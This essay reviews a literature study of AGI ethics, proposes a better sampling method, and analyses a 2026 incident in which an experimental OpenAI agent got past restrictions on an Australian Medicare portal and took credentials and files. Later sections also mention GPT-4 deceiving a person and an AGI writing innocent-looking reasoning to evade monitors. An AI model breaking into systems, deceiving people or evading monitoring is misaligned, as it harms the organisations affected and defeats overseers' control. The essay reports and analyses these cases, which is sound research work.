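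He searched both databases for texts that combined "ethic" with "artificial general intelligence", "AGI", "superintelligence" or "high-level machine intelligence". He removed duplicates, unpublished work and three irrelevant articles, which left 81 articles and books. Of these, 38 came only from the engineering database, 39 only from the philosophical one and 4 from both.

Graham then marked every passage about ethics and gradually grouped the passages into broader themes. A theme counted as present if a text spent at least a paragraph arguing for the relevant view. He reported on the seven debates he considered most significant, and found that the two groups largely agreed on four of them:

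- Existential risk: preventing a catastrophe comes before pursuing AGI's benefits.
- The future: people alive today have strong obligations to later generations, who would never exist if AGI caused extinction.
- Consciousness: a conscious AGI might be responsible for its actions, and it might suffer. Graham thought the two groups agreed here mainly because neither knew much about consciousness.
- Human identity: people may merge with machines until it is hard to say who is still human.

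The groups differed on the other three. On governance, technicians wanted technical experts to have more authority, partly because they expected politicians to respond to public fear with short-sighted rules. Philosophers preferred wider public participation, and some doubted that anyone could be an expert on a machine nobody had built.

The second disagreement was about moral theory. Technicians were more willing than philosophers to rely on deontology, which judges actions by rules and duties. Goertzel and a co-author, for example, proposed asking whether an action would still be acceptable if the people involved swapped places. Philosophers worried that an intelligent machine would find loopholes in any set of rules. Graham had expected technicians to favour utilitarianism, which judges actions by how much good or harm they cause, but neither group liked it much.

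Finally, technicians were more hopeful that an AGI could discover moral facts, or moral truths that hold regardless of what anyone thinks. One of the philosophical texts warned that if no such facts exist, a machine built to find them might adopt arbitrary principles and treat them as facts.

The contrast between "technicians" and "philosophers" is less clear than it looks, because Graham sorted texts by database, not by the author's profession. He quotes a paper co-written by the philosopher Nick Bostrom as an example of what technicians think about democracy. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, appears in both groups with nearly the same objection to rules. Among the technicians he says no set of rules can cover every situation, and among the philosophers he says explicit rules are unlikely to serve their purpose. Some of the difference between the groups may therefore reflect which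 journals the two databases cover.

### What a search for "AGI" misses

Graham searched for texts that mention AGI or a closely related term, so his corpus can't show that the AGI debate has its own subject. For that, he would also have needed texts about other kinds of AI and evidence that writers argue differently about those systems.

In one text in the corpus, Singer claims that almost every moral claim about one emerging technology "can be literally duplicated with reference to any of the other technologies". Graham quotes this to support the idea that moral views converge. But if Singer is right, most claims about the ethics of AGI also apply to other technologies. Singer probably exaggerates, since the worry that a machine might suffer doesn't apply to a new vaccine.

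The search also misses work on the same concerns under other names. It would leave out a paper on "human-level AI", "transformative AI" or "powerful AI", the term Amodei prefers, unless the paper also used one of Graham's four terms. The most important omission is work by authors who avoid "AGI" on principle, because they may well hold different views from those who use it.

The corpus would also change as the term "AGI" spreads. Graham assembled his in about 2019, before ChatGPT, when the term was much less common. An author today may mention AGI in the introduction to a paper that is only about a customer-service chatbot. "Superintelligence" is also one of the search terms, and the American order tells federal agencies to write it instead of "artificial intelligence". A repeat of the search might therefore return articles about narrow AI, such as software that sorts an agency's post.

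If the repeat found much more discussion of privacy than Graham did, the corpus alone could not show whether writers on AGI had become more interested in privacy or privacy scholars had started using the word "AGI".

Graham's results are still useful as a description of what people who used these terms were arguing up to 2019.

### Sampling by concern

A better study would start from a moral concern and leave the kind of machine open. It could work as follows:

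1. Define the concern without naming a technology, for example "who should have authority over a powerful computer system?"
2. Search databases in engineering, philosophy, law and policy with many different terms, then follow the references in the texts found, so that unusual vocabulary doesn't exclude relevant work.
3. Record which system each text discusses: narrow AI, general-purpose AI, a human-level AGI, a superintelligence, or none in particular.
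4. Record the evidence for each main claim, such as documented cases, experiments, forecasts, analogies or thought experiments.
5. Record the author's discipline and conclusion, and have a second person code some of the texts independently.
6. Compare the conclusions and the evidence across systems, one concern at a time.

The third step separates human-level AGI from superintelligence, since Graham used "AGI" to cover both. In his section on governance, he cites a philosopher's argument that a superintelligence might complete science and so make human expertise irrelevant. That argument has little force for a machine that is only as capable as a typical professional. Someone could favour expert control of such a machine but think expertise worthless for controlling a superintelligence.

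Suppose the final comparison covers 50 texts in which engineers discuss governing AGI and 50 in which they discuss governing current systems. If engineers want experts in charge in 30 of the AGI texts and 29 of the others, Graham's finding is about engineers and has little to do with AGI. If the numbers are 30 and 12, something about AGI seems to make engineers trust the public less, and the debate on AGI ethics has at least one conclusion of its own.

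Comparing the evidence used in the two debates could give a different answer from comparing their conclusions. Some of Graham's technicians concluded from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, that funders should give modest sums to many AGI groups instead of paying for one crash programme. If people who write about current systems rely on the same history, the two debates share evidence even where their participants recommend different policies.

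Other researchers have already collected writing about AI ethics in general. *What do academics say about artificial intelligence ethics?* covers 221 peer-reviewed articles from medicine, law, science and engineering, and business and marketing. It examines whether AI ethics is a coherent field with shared concepts, philosophical foundations and citations, mostly by counting the terms in each article.

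A fair comparison between these 221 articles and Graham's 81 would need both sets to cover the same disciplines. Philosophy is not among the four subject areas of the 221 articles, while nearly half of Graham's corpus came only from a philosophical database. If the 221 articles contained less about consciousness, the reason might be that doctors and lawyers seldom write about it, whatever kind of machine they have in mind.

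A sample chosen by concern still depends on which concerns are listed. A list based on Graham's seven themes would leave out copyright, and one based on guidelines for business software would probably leave out machine suffering. The list should therefore draw on both literatures. The coding could also record the differences in time, certainty and extremity that Prunkl and Whittlestone describe.

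### The seven themes and their counterparts

Until someone does such a study, we can make a rougher comparison by checking whether each of Graham's themes has a counterpart in writing on current systems. The last column of the table is a judgement of how similar the questions are, not a measure of how often they are discussed.

| Graham's theme | Nearest counterpart for current systems | How close |
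|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | Serious accidents and misuse, and criticism of AI hype | Partial |
| Obligations to future generations | Lasting inequality and environmental damage | Partial |
| Consciousness and morality | Who is responsible when software harms someone | Close for responsibility, weak for suffering |
| Human identity | How smartphones and wearable devices change people | Partial |
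| Experts or the public | Who should write and enforce the rules for AI | Close |
| Rules or consequences | How a self-driving car should act in an unavoidable crash | Partial |
| Moral facts | Tests of whether a system behaves ethically | Almost none |

Current systems raise the question of who should govern in nearly the same form as AGI does. In its April reply to a parliamentary inquiry, *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026), the Australian Government said that established laws would remain the foundation for dealing with the risks of AI. This leaves most decisions with legislators, courts and existing regulators. A technician in Graham's study might object that these people do not understand the technology, and a philosopher might reply that they at least answer to voters. Both arguments apply equally to AGI and to a hospital's diagnostic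 program.

The dispute over rules versus consequences also applies to current systems, but more narrowly. *Reading the ethicists*, a forum post that reviews articles on AI in the journal *Science and Engineering Ethics*, mentions a car that will hit either one person or two. The post points out that the car's developers don't need to test it on medical ethics. They can check what it does in a limited number of road situations. Nobody could list in advance all the situations an AGI might face, so the philosophers' worry about loopholes is more serious for AGI.

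The same post discusses a paper by Bauer, who argues that ethical behaviour in current AI may depend on how society ought to be arranged. His example is a high-frequency trading program, which buys and sells shares within fractions of a second. Whether such a program can be ethical depends partly on whether markets should work that way. Graham's debate between rules and consequences does little to address such questions, so writers on AGI can learn something here from the literature on current systems.

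A search for work on existential risk would group together authors who are answering different questions. Most of Graham's authors want to prevent the danger, whereas Westerstrand, Westerstrand and Koskinen (2024), in *Talking existential risk into being*, study the effects of talking about it. They examine the argument that AGI is possible or even inevitable and could threaten humanity. They treat this argument as a discourse, a way of talking that influences companies and governments now, and connect it with hype about AI.

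The debate about moral facts in AGI ethics has almost no counterpart in the ethics of current systems. The closest is research on whether AI systems make ethical decisions. LaCroix and Luccioni write in a paper on benchmarks for AI ethics that no standard for measuring this is generally accepted. But anyone who designs such a test expects people to provide the standard, while some of Graham's technicians hoped that the machine would discover it. For example, a bank may check whether its lending program treats applicants fairly, but it is unlikely to use the program to find out whether fairness is objective.

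The comparison can also start from the ethics of current systems. LaCroix and Luccioni list safety, fairness, accountability and transparency as typical questions of AI ethics. Fairness is not one of Graham's seven themes, but it comes up in the debate about governance, where a philosopher doubts that everyone will benefit equally from AGI. Privacy is not one of the themes either, but Graham reported only the debates he thought most significant, so its absence doesn't show that writers on AGI ignore it. An AGI that managed people's messages, money and medical appointments would raise privacy concerns at least as serious as those of current software.

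### When a finding about current systems applies to AGI

Two literatures can share a question without being able to share evidence. A finding about current systems supports a claim about AGI if three conditions hold:

1. The cause of the finding would also be present in an AGI.
2. That cause would persist as the system's abilities grow.
3. The finding does not depend on a safeguard that works only at present levels of ability.

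One program told huskies from wolves by detecting snow. An AGI that learned from data could also pick up misleading patterns, so the first condition may hold. The second is doubtful, because a more capable system with more varied data would probably learn that wolves also appear without snow. The case is therefore weak evidence that an AGI would misidentify animals, but it may still be good evidence that a system can score well on a test while using a bad method.

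A lending program can copy its bank's past discrimination if its developers trained it to predict the bank's old decisions. A more capable program would only predict those decisions more accurately, so an AGI given the same goal would probably discriminate too.

The third condition matters most for reassuring findings. Suppose a company's staff read a model's written reasoning and catch nearly every attempt to deceive a customer. This shows that the company can manage its current model, but it may not show that anyone could manage an AGI, which might write innocent-looking reasoning while doing something else. A safeguard such as cutting off a machine's network access may depend less on people being able to tell what the machine is doing.

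Alarming findings need a similar check. If a system did harm because its developers left out an easy precaution, the harm may be better evidence about those developers than about more capable machines.

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, the science news service Scimex published experts' reactions. One expert warned that the same system may behave very differently if its tools, access, time or safeguards change. An ethicist who cites an incident as evidence about AGI should therefore describe all four.

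A finding that fails one of the conditions can still show that something is possible. GPT-4's false claim to have poor eyesight shows that a language model can mislead a person in order to complete a task, but not how often an AGI would do so.

### The agent on the Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI gave an experimental model a question about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. The model was for internal use only and ran without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. In a statement reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), OpenAI said it sets such tasks to train models to find and interpret published statistics.

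After the model had difficulty finding the answer, it got past the restrictions on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved internal files, login credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files to the system. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for how it had responded.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. The model entered the portal on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after searching billions of earlier runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the entry, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address for tips from the public. Agency staff noticed the email the next day.

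#### Privacy and accountability

The harm to privacy appears to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had opened patients' records. *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (News, 2026) reports that, according to Australian officials, the portal held aggregate statistics and was separate from the systems for individual claims. Aggregate statistics can still identify people, for example when only one person in a small town takes a certain medicine. A privacy lawyer would check for this in the same way if the intruder had been a person.

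In an earlier case, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada helped investigate whether OpenAI complied with privacy law when it collected, used and disclosed Canadians' personal information through ChatGPT. That case concerned how the company handled data for a product it had chosen to offer, whereas nobody at OpenAI had decided to take the Medicare files.

This makes accountability harder to assign, but OpenAI still chose to run the model with fewer safeguards and a connection to the internet. OpenAI also controlled what the Australians knew. In its first email, it said it had found no evidence of access to credentials, yet in its public statement 18 days later, it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Services Australia therefore began its investigation with a wrong account of what had happened.

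The agency also had responsibilities. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted investigators to find out why government systems had not detected the breach. The Australian National Audit Office has separately found Services Australia only "partly effective" in managing the privacy of its clients' information, though this finding concerned the agency's general arrangements, not this portal.

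Ordinary rules on the responsible use of AI did not fit the case well. Professional Services Review, another Australian agency, applies the national AI ethics principles, which include privacy, transparency and accountability. According to its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) transparency statement*, its chief operating officer is accountable for the agency's use of AI. This arrangement works for software an agency has chosen to use, but Services Australia had not chosen OpenAI's agent and did not know it was there.

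The law was also unclear. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a repost of a news report, says that the agent broke no current law. It also says the federal police did not investigate, but the reason they gave was that nobody had formally reported a crime, so it is still unclear what a court would have decided.

In November the government accepted all the recommendations of a review of the incident. According to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, Albanese promised a new regulator and a law requiring AI companies to report such incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic had told parliament that they would welcome a reporting law, and acknowledged that they could still decide whether to notify anyone. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points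 out that the review creates no new duty and only asks officials to consider reporting requirements.

#### Control over capable systems

None of these questions depends on how capable the model was. A careless employee with the same task could have caused the same breach. The case also matters to AGI ethics because OpenAI gave the model a harmless task and nobody told it to break in. When the permitted route failed, the model found another, and OpenAI took almost two months to notice.

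The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* reports that Australia's signals intelligence agency now lists the unintended actions of AI agents as a new kind of threat. Security staff can often consider what a human attacker would want and protect whatever is most valuable. That helps less against an agent searching for a figure for spending on skin medicines, because it may try any system that could contain the figure.

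Suppose an ethicist cites the case as evidence that an AGI would break rules to complete its tasks. To meet the first condition, the ethicist must identify a cause, and at least two are plausible. Training may have rewarded the model more for finding answers than for admitting that it couldn't. Or the model may have misjudged what it was allowed to open. Permission can be unclear, as OpenAI says it was in a related incident where its agents used an exposed access key to query a Victorian health agency's reporting system.

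The two causes lead to different conclusions under the second condition. A more capable model should be better at recognising that files are off limits, so misjudgement would probably become less common. Pressure to produce an answer might not weaken, and it would become more dangerous as models got better at finding security flaws. Researchers could test which cause matters more by giving models of different ability the same unanswerable question, with a clear notice that certain files are forbidden. Misjudgement would be a poor explanation if the more capable models opened the files at least as often as the weaker ones.

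The third condition limits what the case shows, because the model lacked some of OpenAI's usual safeguards. The company has since added others. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee in October that the company now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unexpected internet use. He said this system allowed OpenAI to notify the state of New South Wales of another intrusion within 48 hours.

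Faster notification is an improvement for current agents, but it is weak evidence that the same monitoring would control an AGI. A more capable system might make an intrusion look like ordinary browsing, and the monitoring would then not send an alert.

The Medicare case therefore supports a limited claim about AGI, that a capable system can do harm while pursuing an ordinary task, even without a malicious user or a malicious goal. It gives much less support to the claim that an AGI would try to gain power or resist being switched off, because the model's known actions are consistent with simply looking for an answer.

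A privacy lawyer might write about OpenAI's late email, and a safety researcher might write about how to train models to stop when they meet a barrier. A study that sampled texts about unauthorised actions by AI systems could include both articles, record that they discuss the same system and incident, and compare their conclusions. Graham's search would miss either article if the text didn't include one of his four terms.
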